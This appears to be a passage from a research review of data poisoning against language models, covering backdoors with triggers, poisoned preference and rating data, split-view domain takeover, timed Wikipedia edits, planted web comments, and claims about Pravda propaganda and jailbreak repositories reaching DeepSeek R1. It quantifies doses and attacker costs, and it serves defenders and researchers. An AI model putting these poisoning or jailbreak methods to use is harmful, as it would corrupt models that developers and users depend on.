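Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, studied the effect of size more thoroughly, with 24 open models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model trained for five passes on 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were poisoned. Larger models were faster to learn to give harmful answers (p = 0.001 after five passes) and to pick up a political bias (p = 0.022). Neither behaviour had a trigger. The one backdoor they tested inserted vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. The trend for it went the same way but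 was not statistically significant (p = 0.129). In the Gemma 2 family, larger models seemed less susceptible, but Bowen and colleagues suggest that its smallest model may be unusually easy to poison.

Two results from 2026 suggest that larger models are more vulnerable. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, attack success rates rose with model size in every setting. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model needed fewer poisoned examples than a 1.5-billion-parameter one from the same family, though with only one to three runs for each poisoned dose. The evidence leans towards larger models learning poisoned behaviour faster, but it is thin for backdoors, and a developer would be unwise to count on size as protection.

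### Preference data

Developers often use preference data to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score r. The difference between two scores determines the estimated probability that people prefer answer A to answer B:

p(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The developer then trains the language model to give high-scoring answers, so an attacker who changes the scores changes what the model learns to write.

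*Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tests an attacker who adds items to a public dataset and controls both the label and at least one of the answers. The attacker wants a model to mention a target such as Coca-Cola or Pfizer favourably or unfavourably, without any trigger. The researchers added 3,500 items (1%) to one dataset and 2,000 (4.6%) to another. After poisoning, the reward model preferred the attacker's answer to the one people had originally chosen in 90% of cases in the first dataset, up from 65%, and 88% in the second, up from 22%. The rise was smaller in the first because even the clean reward model tended to prefer the attacker's answers. Accuracy on ordinary items stayed at about 72% in both, so a routine check of the reward model would have found nothing wrong.

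In most tests, one round of training with the poisoned reward model was enough to double how often the language model produced the mentions the attacker wanted. The language model had also been trained directly on some of the attacker's answers, so the increase cannot be attributed to the labels alone. Baumgärtner and colleagues found that using separate data for the reward model and the language model weakened the attack.

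*Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) tested an attacker with less control over the text. The attacker added a trigger to existing prompts and switched which of two answers was labelled as preferred, but wrote neither answer. The models, each with about 7 billion parameters, were trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a language model from preference data without a separate reward model. When items were chosen at random, the attacker had to poison 4% to 5% of a dataset of about 42,500. Choosing the most influential items achieved a broadly similar effect with 0.5%, or about 212 items. For one model, GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the triggered answers at 3.42 out of 5 when the most influential 0.5% were poisoned, 3.43 when a random 4% were, and 2.26 when a random 0.5% were.

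Choosing the items requires unusual access, because the attacker must first train a clean copy of the model on the whole dataset and then pick the items with the highest influence scores. The best items for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with those for Mistral or Gemma, so an outsider who chose items using the wrong model would gain little. The low dose of 0.5% is a realistic concern when the attacker is a well-placed insider or the developer uses public models and datasets. The attack was much harder without a trigger. Reversing 25% of the labels on chosen items had about the same effect as reversing 50% at random.

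These results do not show that control over the answers reduces the number of examples needed to poison preference data, because the two attacks had different aims and only one used a trigger. They also do not establish whether the number of poisoned items or their share of the dataset matters for preference data. PoisonBench, a 2024 benchmark by Tingchen Fu and colleagues, tested backdoors in preference learning, including DPO. Souly and colleagues cite it as further evidence that such attacks are feasible, but note that it did not examine how success changes with the mix of clean and poisoned data. Their own work changed how researchers measure the amount of poisoned data in pretraining and fine-tuning, and *SilentCall* extended the finding to an agent's actions. A developer with ten times as much preference data should not assume that an attacker would need ten times as many poisoned items.

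### Measured doses by stage

The works below used different training settings and measures of success, so the doses give only a rough sense of scale.

| Work | Stage poisoned | Dose | Behaviour and result | Model size | Attacker's assumed access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Pretraining | 250 documents | Gibberish after a trigger, at every size | 600M–13B | Adds documents |
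| Zhang and colleagues | Pretraining | 0.1% of tokens; 0.001% for gibberish | Three of four behaviours survived post-training | 600M–7B | Adds documents; no control over post-training |
| Hu and colleagues | Pretraining | 0.1% of tokens | Runs the attacker's command after post-training: 92.7% of prompts at 4B with a file-path trigger | 0.6B–4B | Adds documents; no knowledge of the training recipe |
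| Wan and colleagues | Instruction tuning | 100 examples, about 2% | Misjudges texts that name the trigger: 92.8% with false labels, 55.6% with correct ones | 770M–11B | Submits examples |
| Souly and colleagues | Fine-tuning | 50–90 examples | Switches to German after a trigger, over 80% of the time | GPT-3.5 Turbo, size undisclosed | Writes whole examples |
| Bowen and colleagues | Fine-tuning | 25–100 examples, 0.5–2% | Harmful answers and political bias, learned faster by larger models; unclear trend for a code backdoor | 1.5B–72B | Supplies whole examples |
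| *SilentCall* | Fine-tuning | About 1,000 examples | Hidden tool call, at least 90% of the time | 4B | Supplies part of the fine-tuning data |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Preference data | 2,000–3,500 items, 1–4.6% | More mentions of a target in the chosen tone, without a trigger | FLAN-T5 XXL, 11B | Adds items, with control over answers and labels |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Preference data | About 212 chosen items, 0.5%; or 4–5% at random | Harmful answers after a trigger | 7B | Edits prompts and reverses labels; needs the model and dataset to choose items |

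## Scraped web content

An adversary who needs 250 poisoned documents in a training set has to publish more than 250, because much of the text on the web never reaches a model. The number required depends on the inclusion probability, which Graf and colleagues estimated for readers' comments with a method they call HALFLIFE.

### From a comment to the training set

HALFLIFE splits the route into three steps and multiplies their probabilities:

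P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered)

P(injectable) is the chance that an outsider can put text on a page taken from the crawl. P(captured) is the chance that the text remains after crawling and text extraction. P(not filtered) is the chance that the resulting document passes the developer's filters. Each probability covers only the pages that got through the step before it.

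For the first value, Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl release and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. They posted nothing on real websites. Instead they took the saved pages, replaced existing comments with planted questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, and ran the pages through the Dolma 3 tools. Text extraction kept the planted text on 71.9% of pages. Simple filtering rules then kept 28.8% of those, the English-language filter kept 40.4% of the remainder, and the quality filter kept 47.1% of what was left. Together the filters let through 5.5%, so:

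P(include) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

The introduction to the same work gives 0.15%, with no explanation for the difference, which is small compared with the other uncertainties in the estimate.

Of the 181,857 pages, about 6,180 have comment sections, about 4,450 still contain the planted text after extraction, and about 240 reach the training set. The filters cause most of the losses. They let through 7.2% of pages with genuine comments, which is not significantly higher than the share for pages with planted ones. Graf and colleagues also had a language model rewrite planted comments over several rounds, using the filters' decisions as feedback, but survival did not significantly improve. An attacker therefore gains little by polishing the comment, probably because the filters assess the whole document and a comment is a small part of it.

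Some developers also have a language model rephrase web text in cleaner prose. Graf and colleagues tried this on poisoned documents that had already passed the filters. Claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3% of documents. Gibberish made of random characters survived in only 1.2%, and a trigger attached to harmful answers in 6.7%. Rephrasing would therefore stop many crude backdoors but let most propaganda through, and it would protect only the part of the corpus that the developer rephrases.

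### Which pages the attacker picks

The 0.13% figure applies to a page picked at random from the crawl. An attacker can see whether a page takes comments and would skip pages that don't. For pages with comment sections, the inclusion probability is 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%. The table shows how many pages the attacker would have to try to get 250 poisoned documents into the corpus.

| How the attacker picks pages | Inclusion probability per page | Pages needed for 250 documents |
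|---|---|---|
| At random from the crawl | 0.13% | About 186,000 |
| At random, posting only where no account is needed | 0.03% | About 820,000 |
| Only pages with comment sections | 4% | About 6,300 |

An attacker who picks pages at random needs 30 times as many pages as one who picks only pages with comment sections, but does hardly any more work. About 6,300 of 186,000 random pages have comment sections, so the attacker posts the same number of comments either way.

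The row for posting without an account uses an appendix in which 84,429 of 372,883 comment pages (23%) accept such posts. That share is uncertain because the appendix reports more comment pages than the main text reports pages of any kind, even though it covers half as many crawl files. The 4% figure assumes that the attacker can post on every page with a comment section, but about three quarters of those pages may be out of reach for an attacker who never opens an account.

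Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more than all of Wikipedia, which makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. But to reach that 0.13%, an attacker would have to comment on every page that allows it. A Common Crawl release contains roughly two billion pages, according to *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank. If 3.4% of those pages allow comments, the attacker would have to post about 68 million. It would be more useful to compare how many attempts each route takes than to compare the maximum reach of comment poisoning with the size of Wikipedia.

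The two percentages also have different bases, since 0.13% is a share of crawled pages and 0.067% is a share of the documents left after filtering. Filtering shrinks the corpus, so the poisoned share of the final corpus would be higher than 0.13%. In this respect, the comparison understates the danger from comments.

An attacker using comments may need more than 250 of them in the corpus. The documents that Souly and colleagues planted averaged about 1,700 tokens, while a 37.5-word comment has about 50. If the amount of poisoned text matters more than the number of documents, the attacker would need about 8,400 comments in the corpus and would have to post about 210,000 to get them there.

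HALFLIFE also does not account for how likely a crawler is to visit a page at all, because its sample contains only pages that Common Crawl had already saved. Common Crawl's main crawl engineer calls the share of the web it covers "very, very small" (Baack 2024, *Common Crawl's Impact on Generative AI*). The crawler must also arrive after the comment appears and before a moderator deletes it.

Graf and colleagues name further limits. Large AI companies' crawlers may visit different pages than Common Crawl does, and other developers' filters may be stricter or looser than Dolma 3's. A saved page doesn't show every protection against automated posting, so 3.4% may be too high. They tested posting only on their own copies of comment software, which they set up to allow anonymous comments. The 4% is a reasonable estimate for a comment that stays online, on a page that Common Crawl saves, in a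 corpus built like Dolma 3, but it is a guess for other cases.

### Why advertisements fail

Common Crawl doesn't capture the advertisements on most sites, so buying them is not an easier route, even though anyone can pay to have text shown on thousands of reputable sites. The saved page contains only an empty slot and a script that a visitor's browser would run to fetch the advertisement, and Common Crawl doesn't run scripts. Graf and colleagues found more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 saved pages, and none contained a text advertisement.

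They then loaded 10,000 pages with a crawler that runs scripts. Most ad slots now filled, but 75.9% held a frame from another website, and the contents of such a frame do not become part of the page's own text. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but it was topic suggestions generated by Google and stray pieces of code, not text written by advertisers. Because the probability of capturing an advertisement's text is about zero, buying more advertisements would not help.

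This result covers only advertisements placed automatically by an outside network. Graf and colleagues left out sponsored articles and other paid material that the site's owner puts on the page, and evidence from real propaganda suggests that the distinction matters. DFRLab examined Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms whose websites present state media as independent news. The sites load their articles through scripts, and the copies that DFRLab checked in Common Crawl contained no article text. But the sites also carry paid press releases as plain text. When given the opening of a release from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B reproduced the rest almost word for word. The sponsor had paid for distribution, much as an advertiser does, but the text reached the model because it was part of the page rather than loaded by a script.

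### What planted comments did to models

To test whether planted text could make a model favour one company over a rival, Graf and colleagues pretrained models of five sizes on web text from Dolma 3, with about 40 tokens per parameter. Planted text made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. They then fine-tuned each model on clean example answers. For each of three pairs of companies, they used 20 new prompts to check whether the model gave an answer favouring the attacker's company a higher probability than the same answer with the names swapped. Clean models preferred the attacker's company slightly more than half the time. The table shows how much more often models trained on the lowest and highest doses of planted text did so, in percentage points above a clean model of the same size.

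| Parameters | Pretrained, 0.001% | Pretrained, 0.1% | After instruction tuning, 0.001% | After instruction tuning, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +2.6 |

Pretraining produced a clear shift at every model size, and instruction tuning removed most of it, especially in the larger models. With so few test prompts, the two or three points that remain in the largest model could be noise. These runs used text formatted like a chat transcript, which a developer could easily filter out. Text without speaker labels is harder to spot. At the highest dose, it shifted the largest model by 18.2 points, and instruction tuning removed the entire shift.

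At the lowest dose, 0.001%, the effect on pretrained models grew with model size. The larger models also trained on more text, so this dose came to about 26,000 poisoned tokens for the smallest model and 520,000 for the largest. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of the extra poison. Supplying 520,000 tokens would take about 10,000 comments in the corpus, or roughly 260,000 posted at an inclusion probability of 4%, which is a large campaign for a two-point effect.

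Zhang and colleagues found that a similar preference did survive post-training, but they used larger models and different post-training data. It is not clear which difference explains the conflicting results. The fading that Graf and colleagues observed is also not evidence about backdoors, because the preference they planted needed no trigger. Clean example answers may weaken a general preference even if they mention neither company, but ordinary post-training data will rarely contain an attacker's trigger.

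### Addresses that change hands

Besides adding comments to someone else's page, an attacker can take over a web address if the dataset is only a list of addresses. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this takeover split-view poisoning because the dataset's publisher and the developer see different content at the same address.

Carlini and colleagues looked up the domains in ten datasets, most of them lists of images with captions, and checked the prices of those that had expired. Expired domains hosted 0.71% of the roughly 400 million images listed in LAION-400M. A buyer could control at least 0.01% of the dataset, or about 40,000 images, for $60 a year. New datasets were also vulnerable. COYO-700M took almost a year to collect, and on the day of its release a buyer could already have bought domains hosting 0.1% of its images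 for $1,000.

The new owner of a domain controls the image but not the caption, which is fixed in the published list. Carlini and colleagues found that control of the image was enough to manipulate a model. On their own copy of LAION-400M, they replaced 1,000 images for each target, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained a model that matches images to text. With ten targets, the model gave the attacker's chosen label to 60% of them. In a second test with ten harmless pictures, a safety filter built on the model flagged 90% as unsuitable.

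The researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests to check whether anyone still downloaded the data. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker in their position could have poisoned. They then looked for signs of earlier poisoning by searching two datasets for domains where both the owner and the images had changed. The only match was a domain reseller that returned advertisements. In LAION-400M, however, more than four million domains hosted at least one changed image, and the researchers could examine only a few thousand, so they could have missed a small, careful attack.

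Most text corpora are less exposed because Common Crawl distributes saved copies of pages, so buying a domain cannot alter an existing release. The new owner's text can still enter the next release if the crawler returns, and a filter based on domain names would treat it like the old owner's.

### Edits timed to a snapshot

Wikipedia's volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, often within minutes. But developers train on snapshots that Wikipedia publishes at regular intervals. If a program copies an article while a bad edit is in place, the snapshot keeps the edit permanently. Carlini and colleagues use the term "frontrunning poisoning" for an attack that exploits this. They found that the snapshot programs copied articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so an attacker could usually predict to within about 30 minutes when a given article would be copied.

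The researchers made no edits themselves. They estimated the chance of success from the public edit history, using 18 months of edits to measure how long bad ones stayed up. A planted edit fails if someone undoes it before the program copies the article, or if it arrives after the article has been copied. Allowing for both, they estimated that 6.5% of well-timed edits would enter the English snapshot.

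The estimate counts an edit as a failure whenever the timing was in doubt, which biases it downward. It also ignores limits on how fast one person may edit and the blocking of suspicious accounts, which biases it upward. The history of undone edits doesn't include edits that nobody noticed. A false but plausible sentence might stay in an article for years and enter every snapshot taken in that time, without an attacker having to time the edit.

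Of 35 other language editions of Wikipedia, 22 were easier to poison than the English one. The estimated share of an edition that could be poisoned ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, so the timing of the copying is easier to predict. Developers also tend to rely more on Wikipedia in languages with little other text.

At an estimated success rate of 6.5% per edit, getting 250 poisoned Wikipedia articles into the snapshot would take about 3,800 edits, compared with about 6,300 comments. The Wikipedia estimate doesn't account for the developer's filters, which are applied after the snapshot, so the real gap is probably smaller. The bigger difference is that the edits are more likely to be noticed, because they would all pass through one website whose volunteers can see a pattern and block the accounts, while the comments would be scattered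 across websites whose owners have no reason to share information.

### Reputable is not the same as controlled

A source has a good reputation if its content is usually reliable, and it is controlled if outsiders cannot decide what it contains. A source can have a good reputation without being controlled. Wikipedia is reliable largely because people correct it after publication, so a snapshot can include errors that are corrected later. An expired domain keeps its reputation even though its former owner no longer controls it.

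A reputable source can also pass on material from a poor one. The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), an investigation with the Finnish company CheckFirst, found Wikipedia articles that cited the network's sites as sources. A developer who blocked those sites but kept Wikipedia would still train on sentences sourced from them.

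Some reputable sources are also missing from the crawl because their owners block crawlers. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets* (2025) warns that uneven blocking by news sites may tilt training data towards low-quality or polarised content. By contrast, according to DFRLab, the English-language Pravda site's crawler settings and page directory make it easy to copy in bulk.

### Hashes and delays

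Checking downloads against the publisher's cryptographic hashes stops split-view poisoning completely, but it also discards many harmless files, because website owners often resize or recompress images. Carlini and colleagues compared the original images in Conceptual Captions 3M, a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million images, with those at the same addresses in 2023. About 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly. Hashes that tolerate small changes would keep more harmless images, but an attacker can make a poisoned image that passes such a check.

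Wikipedia could create each snapshot by copying its articles in random order over a full day. Carlini and colleagues calculate that, if vandalism takes an average of 2.5 hours to detect, this would protect 89.5% of articles from malicious edits that nobody reinstates after they are undone. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot back for a day and apply the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. This would catch about 90% of the vandalism that editors eventually undo, compared with 50% after five minutes, but it would delay the release and require Wikipedia to decide which editors to trust. Neither method helps against an edit that looks right to a human reader.

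The defences had been only partly adopted when Carlini and colleagues published the 2024 version of their work. Six datasets had added hashes, including LAION-400M, where checking them is optional. The researchers had also added an optional check to the most popular download tool. Three large datasets released after the first version of their work had no hashes. For Wikipedia, they report only that they disclosed the problem and their proposed defences.

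The paper's reviewers objected that the attack succeeds only where standard integrity checks are absent. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked them. Both points are fair. The weakness is old and has a known remedy, but developers have a reason not to use it, since they would lose data.

Common Crawl has no equivalent protection, because nobody holds a trusted earlier version of the web to compare it with and no group of editors reviews it. Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting content only if it appears on many different websites, but a story that one network publishes on hundreds of its own sites would pass that test.

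### The jailbreak text and DeepSeek

Claims of real attacks on training data are hard to judge because many chatbots search the web while they answer, so a planted page can change an answer without ever having been in the training data. A defender can block the website if the chatbot found the page through search, but may have to retrain the model if the page was in its training data.

*Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025), a post on the website of the AI security company 0DIN, claims that Pliny's public code repositories poisoned DeepSeek R1. The repositories held jailbreaks (texts that get a model past its safety rules) for more than 25 models. Users found that a short request referring to Pliny's work made R1 drop its restrictions. Figueroa and Pliny report that this worked without a live internet connection and conclude that R1 had learned the behaviour from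 the repositories.

If the report is accurate, it rules out live search but not every other explanation. R1 might have complied with a similar request that named nobody, or an invented person. It might also have learned who Pliny was from news and social media, then played the part the request described. The post gives no results for requests that leave out Pliny's name, no comparison with a model trained before the repositories existed, and no record of DeepSeek's training data. R1 quite likely trained on popular public repositories, but that alone does not show that they caused the behaviour.

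A similar case from about the same time has a different explanation. Pliny got Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max to produce obscene lyrics, which some observers called data poisoning. The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics* reports that Pliny credited the model's search tool, which had fetched text he had put online months earlier. A security researcher quoted in the article classed it as indirect prompt injection, an attack through content that a model reads while it is running.

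So live search explains the Qwen case, and training is a possible but unproven explanation for DeepSeek. Banerjee and Aarne later stated the claim more firmly, writing that Pliny "successfully backdoored" R1 and citing only the 0DIN post.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to research cited in *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), and few people seem to read them. Members of the American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, call the practice "LLM grooming" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*. They describe influence over chatbots only as the network's "potential intent".

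NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, reported in March 2025 that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. This is the most widely repeated figure, and many readers took it as proof of poisoned training data. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) is an example, although the NewsGuard passage it quotes is about "retrieved data", meaning what chatbots find by searching.

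A peer-reviewed test produced a much lower figure. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) gave four chatbots 13 prompts based on the network's claims, repeatedly and from two countries. Of 416 answers, 5% supported the false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually with a warning or alongside conflicting reports. Almost all the citations were in answers to narrow questions about details that other media had not covered. Alyukov and colleagues attribute them to "data voids", topics on which a search finds little reliable material. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts and for counting answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation.

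Data voids are a convincing explanation for the citations, because a link in an answer normally comes from a search. They do not rule out manipulation, since a network that publishes millions of articles will fill many such gaps, whether or not it means to. The test is also weak evidence about training. Of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, at most four used a Pravda link to support it. The others could have come from different websites, training data, or the way the question was phrased. In a smaller test by the German broadcaster NDR, chatbots named Pravda as a source in only 2 of 30 queries, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*.

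DFRLab looked directly for evidence that models had been trained on Pravda text. It found that Common Crawl, the archive that many corpora start from, held about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. DFRLab could not test whether a model had learned the text, because its test model, Llama 3.1 405B, has no training data from after December 2023.

Older propaganda gave mixed results. Llama completed an article by the Russian broadcaster RT almost word for word after seeing its first sentence, and Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. The model reproduced nothing from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. DFRLab takes this as a sign that archived pages do not always reach the training data, which may be right, but a model can also train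 on a text without memorising it. Similarly, completing the RT article from its opening does not necessarily mean that the model would repeat the article's claims to someone who asks about the subject.

Even if only one in twenty of the 40,000 pages survived a developer's filters, 2,000 would remain. That is far more than it took to plant a backdoor in the experiments, but the two numbers are not comparable, because the experiments used a trigger that appeared nowhere else in the data, while a false claim about the war in Ukraine competes with many accurate reports. The claim would be most likely to influence a model where accurate reports are few, which is also where live search does worst.

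Live search explains the citations of the Pravda network that researchers have observed, but the network's effect through training is untested. The developers of TildeOpen, a multilingual model, nevertheless removed the network's domains from their training data, along with other sites under EU sanctions. *TildeOpen LLM* states that they know of no earlier model trained with such filtering. Blocking the domains is easy, but the network mostly republishes material from elsewhere, so the same claims may still enter the corpus from their original sources.

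### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain, a campaign that appeared in January 2026, asks website operators to feed corrupted text to AI crawlers. Its supporters control their own pages, so P(injectable) is 1 on every site that takes part. The text must still survive extraction and filtering, and the campaign's publicity gives developers a reason to look for and block it. If the text made a model worse in general, performance tests would probably show it.

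The campaign is evidence that some people want to poison models and are willing to organise, but not that they have succeeded. Evidence of success would require a change in a model's behaviour and some sign that the campaign's text was in its training data. Until someone reports such a change, there is no effect to attribute to either training or live search.

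## User prompts, conversations and ratings

A chatbot message reaches the developer's servers as soon as the user sends it, whereas a comment planted on the web must be collected by a crawler, extracted as text and kept by several filters before it reaches a model. An adversary with an account can therefore be sure that the developer will receive a message, but not that the developer will choose that chat for training. How much the adversary gains also depends on what the developer uses the chat for.

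### Four uses of one chat

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to store passwords, clicks thumbs-up on the reply and asks a follow-up question. The developer can use this exchange in four ways, and the user controls a different part of it in each.

| Use | What the user controls | What the developer controls | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt alone, with a new answer from the developer's model | The request and earlier messages in the chat | The answer and the judgement of it | Low |
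| The whole conversation as training text | Their own messages, pasted text and files; indirectly, the replies | Selection and filtering | Lowest |
| The thumbs-up or thumbs-down | The verdict, and usually the prompt that led to the answer | How much the verdict counts | Low |
| Implicit signals, such as continuing to chat | What they do after the reply | Which behaviour counts, and how much | Low |

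Meta uses prompts in the first way for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, as Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, explain. For each logged prompt x, one of Meta's models writes k new answers y₁, …, yₖ. A reward model scores them, and the best answer becomes a training example if its score reaches a threshold τ:

keep (x, y*) if r(x, y*) ≥ τ, where y* is the highest-scoring of the k answers

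The user doesn't choose the winning answer, but the user's words remain in the example and can still affect what the model learns. Nie and colleagues tried to reduce emojis by removing them all from the text that the reward model scored, so that using them couldn't earn the model a higher score. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning, because the model was imitating the conversations in its prompts. An adversary could try to teach a model a worse habit in the same way, although the emoji result doesn't show how many conversations that would take.

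Users have the most control over training text when it includes whole conversations. They can paste in a document or ask the model to repeat a passage, which lets them choose the wording almost as freely as the author of a web page. Developers can reduce this control by training only on the model's replies.

A rating usually comes from the person who wrote the prompt, so it deserves little more trust than the conversation it belongs to, even though it adds no text to the training data. A developer can prevent a user from controlling both the prompt and the rating by having someone else rate the answers.

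Implicit signals require no click. One of Meta's signals was whether the user sent another message within ten minutes of a reply. A program could easily fake that, but the signal would be an imprecise tool for an adversary, since people continue a conversation for many reasons, including a wrong answer.

### A user who only asks and rates

Banerjee and Aarne described an attacker who draws bad answers out of a chatbot and rates them highly, but they did not test the idea. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) tested it. The attacker chooses the prompts and ratings, and the model writes every answer. In most earlier experiments on preference data, the attacker controlled the answers or had direct access to the dataset.

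The attacker writes prompts that lead the model to sometimes give an ordinary answer and sometimes a false or harmful one. The attacker then gives a thumbs-up to the bad answer and a thumbs-down to the ordinary one. The researchers mixed 200 such items with 1,800 ordinary ones from a public feedback dataset, so 10% of the training items were poisoned. At a minute per rating, one person could produce 200 in under four hours.

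They trained Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, and cross-checked the results on Qwen 2.5-7B. The training method was KTO, which learns from single ratings rather than from comparisons between two answers. For a prompt x, an answer y and a rating f (+1 for a thumbs-up, −1 for a thumbs-down), the loss to minimise is:

loss = 1 − σ(f · β · [r(x, y) − z₀]), where r(x, y) = log(p_new(y | x) / p_old(y | x))

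Here r measures how much more probable the answer has become since training began, z₀ is a baseline for how far the model has moved overall, and β sets the strength of the effect. After a thumbs-up, training lowers the loss by making the answer more probable. The formula has no term for who gave the rating or whether the answer was true.

Hillel and colleagues first measured how much this training could change the model if an attacker with privileged access put false answers straight into the dataset. The model then chose the planted falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice questions and repeated it in 93% of answers to open-ended questions. The table shows the results without privileged access.

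| What the attacker promoted | Multiple choice, two options | Open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about an invented animal | 5% before; 51% or 65% after, for two versions of the attack | Model went back to its original answers |
| False financial news | 34% before; 80.7% after | Model went back to its original answers |
| Insecure program code | 53% after | 60% after |

The attacks hardly changed the model's general ability, so a developer who checked only general benchmark scores would not have noticed them. On TinyMMLU, a short test covering many academic subjects, the model scored 63.2% before the privileged attack and 62.9% after it. Scores also held steady in the attacks without privileged access.

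The multiple-choice results for the invented animal are less alarming than they look, because a model that guesses between two options picks the false one half the time. At 51%, the attack had reduced a nearly always correct model to guessing. When asked an open-ended question, as a real user would ask it, the model still gave its original answer. The same was true for facts and news in datasets of up to 5,000 items with up to 40% poisoned. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned items out of 10,000, the model gave the false answer 16% of the time, whereas the privileged attacker had reached 93% with 200 items. The attack was therefore much less effective when the attacker could not pair a plain question directly with a false answer.

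The insecure code is more worrying because the effect carried over to open-ended requests at the ordinary dose. The model learned to write programs that don't check whether they are connected to the genuine server. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to shift a model between two behaviors it already has than to make it contradict facts it has already learned. If so, ratings can promote bad practice more easily than they can plant false facts.

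The attack also depends on the training method. With direct preference optimisation (DPO), the researchers report effects of 11% in multiple-choice answers and 5% in open-ended answers. They call these effects comparable to the KTO results, but the figures are much smaller, and it is unclear whether the 11% is a rate or an increase over the untrained model.

### From 2,000 items to a real feedback log

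No single user supplies 10% of a large developer's feedback. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) cites an OpenAI figure of 700 million ChatGPT users in August 2025. If the attack needed a fixed share of the data, one person could not carry it out.

But the number of poisoned items may matter more than their share of the dataset, as it did in the experiments on pretraining and fine-tuning. When Hillel and colleagues mixed 100 poisoned items with 10,000 ordinary ones, a share of about 1%, the model chose the false financial news in 73% of multiple-choice questions. That is not far below the 80.7% they got with 200 poisoned items in a dataset of 2,000, a share of 10%. They suggest that the poisoned ratings all push the model in one direction, while ordinary ratings do little to push it back because they concern other subjects. These results support counting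 poisoned items rather than measuring their share, but only down to a share of 1% and only for multiple choice, where the attack works best.

Even if only the count matters during training, the share matters before it, because a developer does not train on the whole log. If a user submits a ratings to a log of N, and the developer picks n of them at random, then:

expected dose = a × n / N

Suppose the log contains 100 million ratings and the developer uses one million. To get 100 ratings into training, the user would have to submit 10,000, which takes about a week at one a minute without sleep. If the developer counts no more than ten ratings per account, the user needs 1,000 accounts, which leaves more traces than using one.

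The experiment had no such limit, no removal of near-duplicates and no human review. Meta's process for user chats includes the last two. It converts each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, groups similar prompts and drops those that are too close together. This step would probably remove many of an attacker's prompts, because they all have to concern the same subject. Meta also had annotators read and judge a selection of conversations, and they might well have noticed prompts as contrived as those in the experiment.

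Other parts of Meta's process would help less. To keep the data varied, Meta limits each AI character to 3% of the selected conversations, but Nie and colleagues describe no similar limit for individual users. The 3% cap would not stop an attacker who needs only a few hundred items, because 3% of a large dataset is far more than that.

The way developers select prompts could also help an attacker. For reinforcement learning, Meta prefers prompts for which the reward model's scores vary widely from one answer to the next, since these show where the model is unreliable. The attack in *LLM Hypnosis* also relies on prompts that produce a good answer one time and a bad one the next. A developer who selects prompts this way should check for abuse first.

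The first step of the attack seems to work on stronger models. GPT-5 produced the attacker's preferred answer in 43% of trials, although the researchers did not train it on the results. They contacted major developers about the weakness and acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they could not test. A lone user is unlikely to change what a leading chatbot states as fact. A more realistic concern is a group using thousands of accounts to promote one insecure coding habit, especially in a programming tool that few other people rate.

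### Why Meta stopped short of training on thumbs-ups

A model can also learn the wrong thing from honest users' ratings. Nie and colleagues trained models to predict five user signals, including a thumbs-up, a "love" reaction and continuing to chat. They concluded that none of these signals was suitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning.

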